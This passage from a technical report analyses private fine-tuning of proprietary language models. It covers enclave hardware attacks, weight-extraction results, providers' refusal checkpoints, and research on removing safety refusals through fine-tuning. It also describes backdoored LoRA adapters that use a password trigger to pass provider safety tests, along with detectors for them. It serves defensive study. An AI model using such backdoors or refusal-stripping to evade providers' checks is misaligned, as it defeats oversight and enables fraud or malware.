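The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel says it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it did not plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice on the later attack of that name. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

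Some partial defences exist. Intel says that an integrity mode in its newer server chips adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which make two memory addresses point to the same location. AMD's firmware checks for such duplicates when the machine starts, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that an interposer has already got past this check. A full repair would need new encryption hardware, and Sakurai judged in *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) that waiting for such a repair was not realistic.

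Some attacks do not need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only method for extracting the root secret behind attestation on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. Someone with that secret can forge attestation reports. A provider could refuse to send its weights to Milan machines, but it cannot avoid TEE.fail as easily, because that attack affects current chips from both AMD and Intel.

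### When the user owns the machine

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to guard against. Asad and colleagues, by contrast, say that SEV-SNP's users have always had to trust the company housing the machine not to tamper with it physically, though they need not trust the company's software. How much this disagreement matters depends on where the machine is.

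In a guarded data centre, an attacker would have to get an interposer into the building and onto the right server. KU Leuven's researchers suggest that maintenance staff or a government could do it. A hospital might accept that risk, especially if it could confirm that its job was running in that data centre.

Attestation does not normally show this, but several methods now add it. Sakurai's method uses the unique identifier built into each processor. The organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the user checks the identifier in the attestation report against these certificates. A forger with a key from another machine fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the other machine's identifier. Intel has a similar system for its own chips, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies.

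If the provider owns the data centre, it has physical access to the machine that holds the hospital's records, so the hospital has to trust the provider not to attack its own hardware. This still requires less trust than uploading the records in readable form, because the provider would have to tamper with a server to read them, rather than just open a file.

When the server is on the hospital's premises, the provider has to extend that trust to the party it wants to hide the weights from. Someone there can open the server, control its operating system and spend weeks on an attack. With an attestation key from one machine, they could make an unprotected virtual machine look genuine. The provider would see a valid report and release the key that decrypts its weights.

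Proof of location doesn't help here, because it would show that the hospital manages the machine, which the provider already knows and is worried about. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out.

The possible losses are also unequal. An attack in the cloud might expose one hospital's records, which is serious, but an attack on the hospital's premises could expose the whole model, and the provider could never take it back. Every new customer adds to the risk. If a provider shipped its model to 200 sites, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%.

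A provider can reduce the risk by choosing its customers carefully. A large hospital has a lot to lose from a lawsuit and little use for a stolen model, unlike an anonymous company with a new account. The provider could also insist on sealed servers and regular inspections, or on a data centre run by a third party that both sides trust. With a third-party data centre, the records would have to leave the hospital, but only in encrypted form.

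## What users can recover of the hidden weights

Someone who breaks into an enclave gets the whole model. Other users have only what the fine-tuning procedure gives them, such as layers, activations, gradients or final answers. Recovering a hidden model from this material is called extraction.

### Exact and functional copies

An exact copy has the same weights as the original, while a functional copy only has to behave like it. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish several grades of functional copy. The strictest gives the same output as the original for every possible input. A looser one agrees with the original, mistakes included, on the inputs the copier cares about. If $f(x)$ is the original's top answer to an input $x$, $\hat f(x)$ the copy's, and $D$ the source of the inputs, the copy's fidelity is

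$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x) = f(x)\big].$$

The loosest grade of extraction requires only that the copy give correct answers, which it may do more often than the original. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines extraction solely as an attempt to replicate what a model does.

Nobody can recover exact weights from outputs alone, because many different sets of weights behave identically. A common kind of artificial neuron multiplies its input by weights $w$, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies what is left by an outgoing weight $u$. For any positive number $c$,

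$$u\max(0,\; w\cdot x) = \frac{u}{c}\max(0,\; c\,w\cdot x),$$

so doubling $w$ and halving $u$ changes the weights but not the output. Reordering the neurons makes no difference either. This ambiguity is little comfort to a provider, since a rearranged network works just as well as the original.

Even a strict functional copy can take too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks, $3k$ neurons wide, that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy, where $p$ is the number of values each input can have. With 256 brightness levels per pixel and $k = 10$, a network only 30 neurons wide would take about $10^{24}$ queries. But these networks are worst cases, built to respond to only a tiny fraction of inputs, and real models may be much easier to copy.

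### Layers the provider hands over

In offsite tuning, the user may get exact weights without extracting anything. If the provider makes an emulator by leaving out layers and doesn't distill it, every remaining layer is an original. Xiao and colleagues write their layout for OPT-6.7B as 2-18-2, meaning 18 emulator layers with two adapter layers at each end. The share of layers disclosed is therefore

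$$\frac{2+18+2}{32} \approx 69\%.$$

| Model | Layout | Layers disclosed | Share | Of these, exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 2-18-2, not distilled | 22 of 32 | 69% | 22 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2-12-2, not distilled | 16 of 30 | 53% | 16 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2-8-2, distilled | 12 of 24 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT2-XL | 2-16-2, distilled | 20 of 48 | 42% | 4 |

The user also needs the table that turns word-pieces into numbers. BLOOM's table is unusually large, with about a billion weights, and including it raises the disclosed share of that model's weights to about 60%. The middle layers of the distilled emulators started as exact copies of the original layers and then changed. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much they changed, so those layers may still be close to the originals.

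The spacing rule also spreads out the missing layers. Each of the ten layers missing from OPT-6.7B's emulator is directly between two layers that the user has.

A provider could disclose more than it intended by offering emulators in two sizes. Suppose a customer with the 18-layer emulator for OPT-6.7B later received one with 20 layers. The layer-selection rule would choose a different set of layers, and the two emulators together would contain 24 of the 28 middle layers. With the adapter, the customer would hold 28 of the model's 32 layers. The provider could avoid this by always choosing the smaller emulator's layers from those in the larger one.

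What users can recover of the hidden weights does not depend on how well the emulator works, so a low score is not evidence that the weights are secret. OPT-6.7B's emulator does little better than guessing on HellaSwag, although all its layers are taken unchanged from the original model. It scores low because those layers work badly together when others are missing.

### How cheaply lost capability might return

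A user with most of a model's layers could try to restore its general ability by training those layers to work together without the missing ones. The offsite-tuning studies did not test this on an undistilled emulator, so any answer has to be inferred from experiments with other aims.

Some of those experiments suggest that ability on a single task returns easily. Xiao and colleagues trained only the four adapter layers of OPT-6.7B's emulator on WikiText, and its perplexity fell from 44.92 to 13.48. The full model scored 24.24 before tuning, so the tuned emulator beat the untuned original on this kind of text. Training on SciQ's science questions raised the emulator's score from 51.1% to 74.7%, still well below the full model's 90.1%, and training on HellaSwag didn't help. These runs left 18 layers frozen, but a user could train all 22. *FedProxy* trained every layer of a shortened LLaMA2-7B,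 and with half of the model removed, it came within three points of the directly tuned full model on GLUE.

Distillation comes closest to testing general repair. On WikiText, it lowered the perplexity of OPT-1.3B's tuned emulator from 18.44 to 15.54, about halfway to the directly tuned full model's 12.52. This took one pass through a thirtieth of the Pile, a public text collection. However, the training target was activations from the original middle section, which a user wouldn't have. The user would have to train on ordinary text or on answers from the provider's finished model, and would probably need more data.

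A provider could lose more from users repairing its emulator if its model is far better than the open ones. A repaired emulator for OPT-6.7B would have fewer than 5 billion weights, and anyone can already download open models of that size.

### Copies made from gradients

In split fine-tuning, the user receives gradients that depend on the provider's hidden layers. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) tested what a user could do with these gradients on VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier that was 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. The user held the first layers and knew the design of the hidden ones, but not their weights. The server returned gradients but not its predictions.

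The gradient of a single linear layer's output with respect to its input is the weight matrix, so one query can reveal it exactly. Li and colleagues explain that gradients alone can't do this for deeper networks, so they trained functional copies instead. The table gives the accuracy of those copies when the hidden layers stayed fixed or nearly fixed, as in fine-tuning.

| Layers hidden on the server | Copies made without original training images | Copies made with 1,000 training images |
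|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.6–92.0% | 92.0–92.1% |
| 5 | 80.3–84.9% | 90.5–90.8% |
| 8 | 12.5–35.5% | 70.3–71.3% |

The paper's abstract reports a copy with over 90% accuracy when the server hid five layers. Making that copy required the 1,000 training images, and the best version used no gradients. That version came from attaching new layers to the ones the user already had and training the resulting network. Training a whole network from scratch on the same images reached only 49.6% accuracy, so most of the copy's success came from the layers the server had given away, and less from leaked gradient information.

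The copies were also worse on harder problems. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, the copy fell more than 20 points short of the original. A copy of an ImageNet classifier fell ten points short even when the server hid only two layers.

Hiding more layers protects the provider but leaves the user with fewer, which makes the user's images easier to reconstruct. Splits of language models usually hide a much larger share of the layers than the splits in this experiment. In the Llama-3.1-8B split described earlier, 26 of the 32 layers stay hidden, and the trend in the table suggests that a user could recover little of them from gradients alone. But in a U-shaped split the user also receives the activations that leave the hidden section, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a user could recover more with those.

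### Copying an adapter from activations

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, did test activations from a language model, although with far fewer hidden weights. The base model was RoBERTa-large, whose 355 million weights are public. The provider wanted to hide only a LoRA adapter of about 131,000 weights in the last eight layers. For the film-review test, SST-2, the provider had already trained the adapter on 4,000 examples. The user then contributed 16 labelled examples per category.

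The user in this attack follows the procedure, saves the activations it receives and trains its own adapter to match them. With activations from a single batch of 32 texts, the copy gave the same answer as the provider's adapter on 99.2% of SST-2's test sentences. Much of that agreement would be expected without the attack, because two good classifiers are both mostly right and therefore mostly agree. A local model trained on the user's few examples, without any help from the provider, agreed with the provider's adapter 90.6% of the time.

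| Agreement with the provider's adapter | Local model | From activations | From scores | From scores, with added queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 92.2% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| AG News (news topics) | 89.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.4% | 93.0% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

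The activations came from SAP, the split design from 2023. The scores came from PrivTuner (a different system from PrivTune), which computes on encrypted data and shows the user only the final score for each category. For the extra queries, the user slipped 512 public sentences into the batch. Without them, scores were hardly more useful than training alone, and on RTE they were worse. The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 94% from scores, which seems to come from a third system, SecP-Tuning, and also depended on added queries. Without them, agreement was 91.0%, compared with 88.1% for that system's local model.

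RTE is the most informative row because the local model does badly on it. The provider's adapter was 76.8% accurate and the local model 65.1%. The copy made from activations reached 74.8%, so it captured about five-sixths of the provider's advantage over the local model.

One batch can be enough because the adapter is so small. RoBERTa-large has 1,024 activations for each word-piece, and an SST-2 sentence averages 17 word-pieces. A user who sees all the activations for a batch of 32 sentences therefore gets about 557,000 numbers, over four times as many as the adapter contains. The scores for the same batch are only 64 numbers, one per sentence for each of two categories.

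By the same arithmetic, a hospital's records could easily yield as many numbers as there are hidden weights in a base model. In the split of Llama-3.1-8B, the provider hides about 5.7 billion weights and the user receives 4,096 numbers for every word-piece, so about 1.4 million word-pieces would be enough. That doesn't mean anyone could work out the weights from those numbers. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the copier started with the exact base model and had to find only a small correction to it, whereas someone copying a hidden base would have to find nearly everything.

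### Training under secure multi-party computation

Xie and colleagues conclude that to protect the adapter, the user must see nothing that depends on it during training. Their system, also called VeilTune, uses secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate with numbers that neither can read. It divides each secret number $x$, stored as an integer, into two random-looking shares, one for each party, such that

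$$x = x_0 + x_1 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The parties can add two secrets, or multiply a secret by a public number, by each computing on their own shares. To multiply two secrets, they must exchange messages and use random numbers from a third party that colludes with neither of them. VeilTune runs the adapter's whole training step this way, including the backward pass, and at the end reveals the adapter only to the provider.

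VeilTune loses little accuracy, averaging 82.2% across the four tasks, compared with 83.2% for the same training without protection. Most of the technical difficulty comes from an efficient rounding method that occasionally produces an enormous error. VeilTune detects the affected steps and discards them without either party learning which they were. It discarded about 10% of the steps on SST-2 and half on Yelp, where the texts are longer. One RTE run fell to 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing, when the faulty steps were left in.

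The training time and data traffic are much harder to accept. Training on SST-2 took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and 27.7 hours on a slower long-distance one. Each party communicated 3.9 terabytes, or nearly 50 megabytes for each of the roughly 80,000 word-pieces processed. The model was far smaller than those a provider would want to hide. Training on Yelp took 20.5 terabytes and, over the long-distance network, more than five days.

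Keeping the base model secret would add even more overhead. VeilTune avoids a great deal of overhead because the base weights are public, so multiplying by them requires no messages. The user can also run the first 16 layers alone. Neither saving would be possible if the base weights were hidden.

VeilTune's protection also ends with training. Its guarantee excludes attacks on the finished adapter, so if a provider later served the adapted model and returned its scores, users would have another chance to copy the model.

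### The last layer of a production model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used served outputs to recover the last layer of two older proprietary OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The recovery was exact up to an unavoidable ambiguity and cost less than $20 in queries.

The result depends on the shape of that layer. It multiplies a list of $h$ activations by a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $l$ word-pieces in the vocabulary, and $l$ is much larger than $h$. In LLaMA-7B, for example, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is 4,096. However varied the prompts are, the lists of 32,000 scores all lie in a space of only 4,096 dimensions. Enough of these lists reveal $h$, the width of the model, and then the matrix in the form

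$$\tilde W = WG,$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the model's width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the full last layer would cost about $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version. The last layer is a small part of a model, about 2% of the weights in LLaMA-7B, and they saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer.

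OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which made the attack harder or more expensive. But *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as still giving users enough control to work out the probabilities of individual word-pieces.

Hiding the scores does little to protect what the model can do. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems, which raised its mathematics score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained copies from the same open model. A copy trained on only the highest scores for each word-piece gained 12% of the improvement, one trained on complete lists of scores gained 56%, and one trained on the tuned model's written solutions gained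 96%. The last copy probably gained so much more because the solutions include the working.

In offsite tuning and U-shaped splits, the provider gives the user the last layer, so nobody needs to extract it. In a U-shaped split, the user can also run the hidden section's activations through that layer to calculate the complete list of scores for any text, which most public interfaces don't provide. Nie and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that a learner with complete lists can efficiently copy any language model whose scores have a certain simple structure. The scores of real models approximately have this structure. "Efficiently" here describes how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, so copying a large model could still take far too much computation.

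### Which results reach a large proprietary base model

The most successful copiers in these experiments already had most of what they needed. Xie and colleagues' attacker had every weight except the adapter, and Nie and colleagues' copies started from the same base as the model they imitated. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the copies were poor when the server held most of the layers. None of these results shows that a user could recover the hidden middle layers of a large proprietary model.

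Offsite tuning discloses some of a model's layers whatever its size, because the procedure requires it. This also brings the user closer to the conditions in which copying worked. A user with an undistilled emulator has more than half of the original layers and can query the finished model to help fill in the rest. In *Gecko*, a similar combination of exposed weights and queries made an attack much more accurate. A provider that uses offsite tuning for a valuable model would therefore do better to distill the emulator, though distillation also makes the emulator more capable.

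The risk that split fine-tuning poses to a large base model is unknown. The user can collect matching inputs and outputs of the hidden section for millions of tokens, but none of these studies tests how closely the user could copy the section from that data. A provider could reduce the risk by limiting how much text each user may send, if it can stop users from opening extra accounts.

Enclave fine-tuning gives the user the least information about the hidden weights. If the hardware protections work, the user gets only finished answers and perhaps an adapter, which contains changes to the base weights but not the weights themselves. The user can still train another model on the answers, as with a hosted service.

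## Where a provider can refuse a harmful job

A provider has to refuse a job at some stage to stop a customer from fine-tuning the provider's model to write malware or help with fraud. Hosted fine-tuning gives the provider the most opportunities to refuse, because the data, the training run and the finished model are all on machines it controls.

### Six points of refusal

A provider can turn away a customer, reject the data, stop the training, reject the finished adapter, decline to serve the adapted model, or withdraw it later. Which of these it can do depends on what it can see and what it can control.

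| Power | What the provider must see | What it must still control |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn away a customer** | Who is asking, and perhaps why | Access to the service |
| **Reject the data** | The training examples | The start of training |
| **Halt training** | The data, or how partly trained versions behave | Some part of the computation that training can't do without |
| **Reject the finished adapter** | How the tuned model answers test questions | Whether the customer can use the tuned model |
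| **Decline to serve the model** | The customer's requests and the model's answers | The machine that runs the model |
| **Withdraw the model later** | Evidence of misuse, from its own logs or from outsiders | Every working copy |

A provider needs the least information to turn away a customer, because it doesn't have to look at any data. But customers can lie about who they are, and the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges suggest that some may go to great lengths to do so.

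Halting a job partway is probably the least useful power, since the usual measurements give the provider little evidence of the job's purpose. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the loss and the share of word-pieces the model predicts correctly, which measure how well the model is learning but not what it is learning. Microsoft also lets customers pause a job and use the partly trained model, but they can't avoid the final check this way because that version must go through the safety evaluations first.

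Withdrawing a tuned model works only if the provider holds every working copy. Crusoe returns tuned open models to its customers as files, so it could close a customer's account but could not take back the file. OpenAI keeps tuned models on its own servers and can switch them off. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act sooner. Withdrawal can't undo harm the model has already helped to cause.

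### Which models customers can tune

Providers can also choose not to offer a model for fine-tuning, and they increasingly do this with their most capable models.

OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can tune models in the GPT-4.1 family until January. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only model that customers can tune with reinforcement learning, and the company plans to shut down tuned versions of o4-mini on October 23, 2026. The notice gives no reason for the wind-down, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI considers fine-tuning too dangerous. The wind-down is still in OpenAI's notices after the release of GPT-6.

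Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and offers more of them for tuning. In May 2026, its list included GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and several open models. Microsoft had given new customers until March 31 to start tuning GPT-4o. The newest OpenAI model on the list was GPT-5, which customers can tune only with reinforcement learning. Microsoft (2026) announced at the end of May that this service had left preview, but each customer still needs approval.

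In June, the news site The Decoder reported that developers could also fine-tune Microsoft's own MAI models. Such models can be useful without being the most capable. Microsoft quotes one organisation that tuned MAI Code 2 Flash, a coding model, on its own record of past fixes. Where fixes from larger models had needed human rework, the tuned model's fixes were ready to use 44% of the time, at less than a tenth of the cost. Microsoft's account is promotional, and the task was narrow.

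Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its sample jobs. In December 2025, Google Cloud also documented tuning for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two lighter Gemini 2.5 models.

A hospital that wants to start fine-tuning today is too late to use OpenAI's own service. It could tune GPT-4.1 through Microsoft, apply to tune GPT-5, or use one of Google's models. All of these are older or lighter than the best models available, so providers already commonly refuse to tune the best ones, whether or not safety is the reason.

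### Checks before and after training

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the company's most advanced tunable models, describes two checks on each job. Before training, software scans the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set severity, the job fails. After training, the software holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks the model if too many of its answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check. For these evaluations, Microsoft stores only the verdict on the model, not the training data.

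OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm that OpenAI tests the finished model for, including advice on illegal acts, threats, propaganda and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. An honest customer can use this information to repair its dataset, but it could also help a dishonest one work on getting a harmful model past the test. The list doesn't include cyberattacks or biological weapons by name, although the category for illegal acts could cover both.

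Neither company gives the values of its thresholds, so a hospital could not tell in advance whether its model would pass. OpenAI's violence category includes descriptions of death and physical injury, which are common in hospital records. Notes from a psychiatric ward would also describe self-harm. A strict check might block a useful medical model, while a tolerant one might let through a harmful model from another customer.

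Customers have complained about mistaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer says OpenAI's screening rejected a file that followed all the company's rules. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer trained GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings, and the new model failed the safety evaluations. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to fix the problem. These are individual complaints and can't show how often such errors happen, but the second suggests that the same data can pass once and fail later.

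Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft can use a tuned model only if it passes the company's checks. Google Cloud lets customers attach an automatic evaluation to a tuning job, but they choose what it measures, such as fluency in Google's sample code. They also decide what to do about the result, so a poor score doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal.

Once a tuned model is in service, the provider can also monitor its use, as OpenAI does with its abuse-monitoring logs. It can run filters that block individual requests or answers.

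### How little data weakens a model's refusals

Fine-tuning on ten examples compromised OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten was the minimum the service required for any job, and it still is. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, the tuned model agreed to a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and hate speech.

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), argues that hosted fine-tuning can close much of the gap in risk between open and closed models. It advises policymakers to focus more on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks than on whether a model is open or closed.

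Newer models do not seem to be more resistant. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) fine-tuned ten models, five of them from OpenAI, and tested them on a standard set of harmful requests. They used another AI model to judge the answers, and counted an answer as harmful only if it was detailed enough to act on. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

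| | After training on openly harmful examples | After training on 52,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 38.1% |
| Average of all ten models | 97.3% | 38.7% |

The ordinary examples came from Alpaca, a public collection of questions and answers that researchers use to teach models to follow instructions. The results don't include the models' scores before tuning, so some of the 38.7% might predate it. Harmful answers before tuning seem unlikely to explain much of Llama2-7b's result, because it gave harmful answers to about 4% of the requests after training on only ten ordinary examples, compared with 36% after training on Alpaca.

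Xie, Song and Luo think that fine-tuning makes a model forget to connect harmful questions with refusals but keep the knowledge it needs to answer them. If they are right, the hospital could accidentally weaken its model's refusals even if its records contain nothing a screener should reject. This would matter little if only a few doctors used the model to draft reports, but more if the hospital used it to run a public chat service.

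The researchers also defeated screening of the training data, including with GPT-4.1, which shows that such screening is not enough by itself. They checked their data with their own screener, a smaller OpenAI model instructed to look for hidden harm, so the result doesn't measure how often providers' screeners fail.

OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4.1, so a hosted service must have trained the copies in the table and run them on the test questions. One of those copies was trained on openly harmful examples, which raises a question about the providers' other checks. Either the service had weaker checks at the time, the checks missed these models, or customers could query a model before the service had finished checking it.

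### What later checks can catch

The best reply to the failure of data screening is that the later checks don't depend on recognising the data. A test of the finished model looks at how it behaves, whatever it was that changed its behaviour. This should work well against a general loss of refusals. If a model gives harmful answers to a share $q$ of the questions a tester might ask, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions reveal nothing is

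$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a model fails 38% of the time, a 20-question test would miss the problem about once in 14,000 tries. A provider that tolerates a few failures would need slightly more questions.

A narrow change is much harder to find. If only one question in a thousand produced a harmful answer, a test with 500 questions would miss the change 61% of the time. The questions also have to cover the subject the change affects. A customer could make a model better at one kind of cyberattack without changing its answers about hate speech or self-harm.

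Several checks are better than one, but perhaps by less than it seems, because they can miss the same jobs. Suppose a data screener misses 20% of harmful jobs and a test of the finished model misses 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 2% of harmful jobs would get past both. If the test missed only jobs that the screener had also missed, 10% would get through, the same as with the test alone. Microsoft uses the same four categories of harm for both checks, so a harmful job outside those categories could well pass both.

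Monitoring shows the provider the questions the customer actually asks, whereas testing requires the provider to guess them in advance. But a request to find a flaw in a program might come from the company that wrote the program or from someone planning to attack it, and the provider may not be able to tell which from the text alone. Knowing the customer helps, which is a reason to combine monitoring with rules about who can use the service. A filter can stop a harmful answer before the customer sees it, while a review of the logs can only prevent later ones.

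### Seeing a job and controlling its result

In hosted fine-tuning, a provider can both see a job's content and control its result, but it can also do either one without the other.

Before sending a customer the tuned weights, a provider can read every training example, test the finished model thoroughly and refuse the job for any reason. Once it has sent the weights, it cannot monitor how the model is used or withdraw the model, even if its checks were careful.

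Another provider might never see the training data but keep the only working copy of the finished model. It could not reject a dataset for its content, but it could still turn away customers, test the tuned model before anyone uses it, filter its answers and shut it down. It would lose some useful evidence, since the data can reveal a narrow purpose that general tests miss. But OpenAI's 13-category test requires only the tuned model, not the training data.

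Emulators, split networks and enclaves each take away a different combination of these powers.

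## Refusing harmful jobs when the data or the training is hidden

A provider loses the most control with offsite tuning, because a user who has the emulator can train it on anything and never contact the provider again. A hospital would return its adapter to get the better model, but someone building a tool for fraud might be satisfied with the emulator. The provider would then see neither the data nor the finished model, and could have refused only before it sent the emulator.

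### Training the emulator for harm

How much this matters depends on how good a tuned emulator is. The table compares tuned emulators with the provider's untuned full model, using average scores on the eight question-answering tests. The last two columns leave out WebQuestions, where much of the gain probably comes from learning the expected answer format.

| Model and emulator | Untuned full model | Tuned emulator | Untuned full model, seven tests | Tuned emulator, seven tests |
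|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, evenly spaced layers | 48.4% | 35.6% | 54.1% | 39.5% |
| BLOOM-7.1B, evenly spaced layers | 46.0% | 42.0% | 52.2% | 45.8% |
| OPT-6.7B, GradOT | 48.4% | 50.2% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, GradOT | 49.8% | 52.1% | 56.9% | 55.3% |

Xiao and colleagues' evenly spaced emulators score well below the untuned model. Those in *GradOT* beat it on all eight tests together and come within two points of it on the other seven. Xiao and colleagues' privacy condition would not detect this, because it compares the tuned emulator with the plug-in model. GradOT's emulator for OPT-6.7B easily meets that condition, at 50.2% against 55.4%, yet it answers these questions about as well as the model the provider was trying to protect.

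Neither paper trained an emulator for a harmful task, and their scores on school science questions give only a rough idea of the danger. A fraudulent message is short and needs fluent, persuasive writing more than knowledge, so a weak model might be good enough. But a model that makes frequent small mistakes would struggle to write working malware.

The danger also depends on which open models the user could download instead. If the provider's model is much better than those, even a degraded version might be the best model a criminal could get. Such a provider would have to compare its tuned emulator with the best open model, a comparison that none of the offsite-tuning experiments described here made.

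Zhong and colleagues claim that LLEOT effectively reduces misuse of the emulator, but their abstract gives no figures. A dishonest user could train the emulator instead of leaving it frozen, so a convincing test would let the attacker train every layer and then measure how well the resulting model performs harmful tasks.

Even if LLEOT works as claimed, it would protect only against users who keep the emulator. It is designed to give the adapter accurate gradients and would do so whether the training data were patient records or fraud scripts, so a user who planned to return a harmful adapter would benefit as much as the hospital would.

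### Adapters that come back

When the provider gets the adapter back, it is in a much stronger position to refuse harmful jobs, because it runs the plug-in model and can test it just as a hosted service tests a finished model.

A dishonest user could try to get past those tests with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Research on backdoors mostly concerns people who download an adapter from a stranger. In offsite tuning, the customer also makes the adapter, so the trigger could serve as a password. The plug-in model would refuse the provider's test questions but answer the same questions when the user added the password. A password of ten random letters has about 140 trillion possibilities, so ordinary testing would not find it.

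Such an adapter does not seem difficult to make. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor into a LoRA adapter. The paper also studies whether inputs other than the exact trigger activate the backdoor, which would give a tester a better chance of finding it. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker can insert a backdoor without any training. So in offsite tuning, even if the provider could inspect the user's dataset, the user could still add a backdoor to the adapter afterwards.

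The provider can also look for signs of a backdoor in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so a few strong patterns should dominate the change it makes to the model. A LoRA update of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge \sigma_r$. One of their measures is the strongest pattern's share of the total,

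$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \cdots + \sigma_r}.$$

The largest strength's share of the total is 80% when the strengths are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, but 30% when they are 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2. The detector calculates five such measures for each of four attention matrices and feeds the 20 numbers to a simple classifier. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. It then correctly classified all 100 new adapters in the test, half of which were backdoored.

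Even with no misses among 50 backdoored adapters, the true miss rate for each model could still be nearly 6%. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training ones, the letters "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker would not adapt to the detector. Their standard detector examines layer 21, which in offsite tuning would normally belong to the frozen middle section, so a provider would have to build a version for the layers that users train.

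### Harmful updates in federated training

An adapter could make a model good at fraud without a backdoor, by teaching it to write fraudulent messages whenever someone asks. The closest evidence on whether a provider could recognise such an adapter comes from federated fine-tuning, where the server doesn't see the data either.

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had some participants train on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. This lowered the combined model's safety rate by up to 70%, and six standard defences improved it by at most four percentage points. The researchers think the defences failed because harmful and ordinary training teach the model much the same thing, to answer in detail without refusing, so the resulting updates look alike.

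Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. With two malicious participants out of ten, the safety score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 75.8 to 20.8. With three, it fell to 14.8, and the best of seven standard defences raised it only to 20.6. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful updates from changes in the model's first layer. The three versions of their method raised the score to between 66 and 77.

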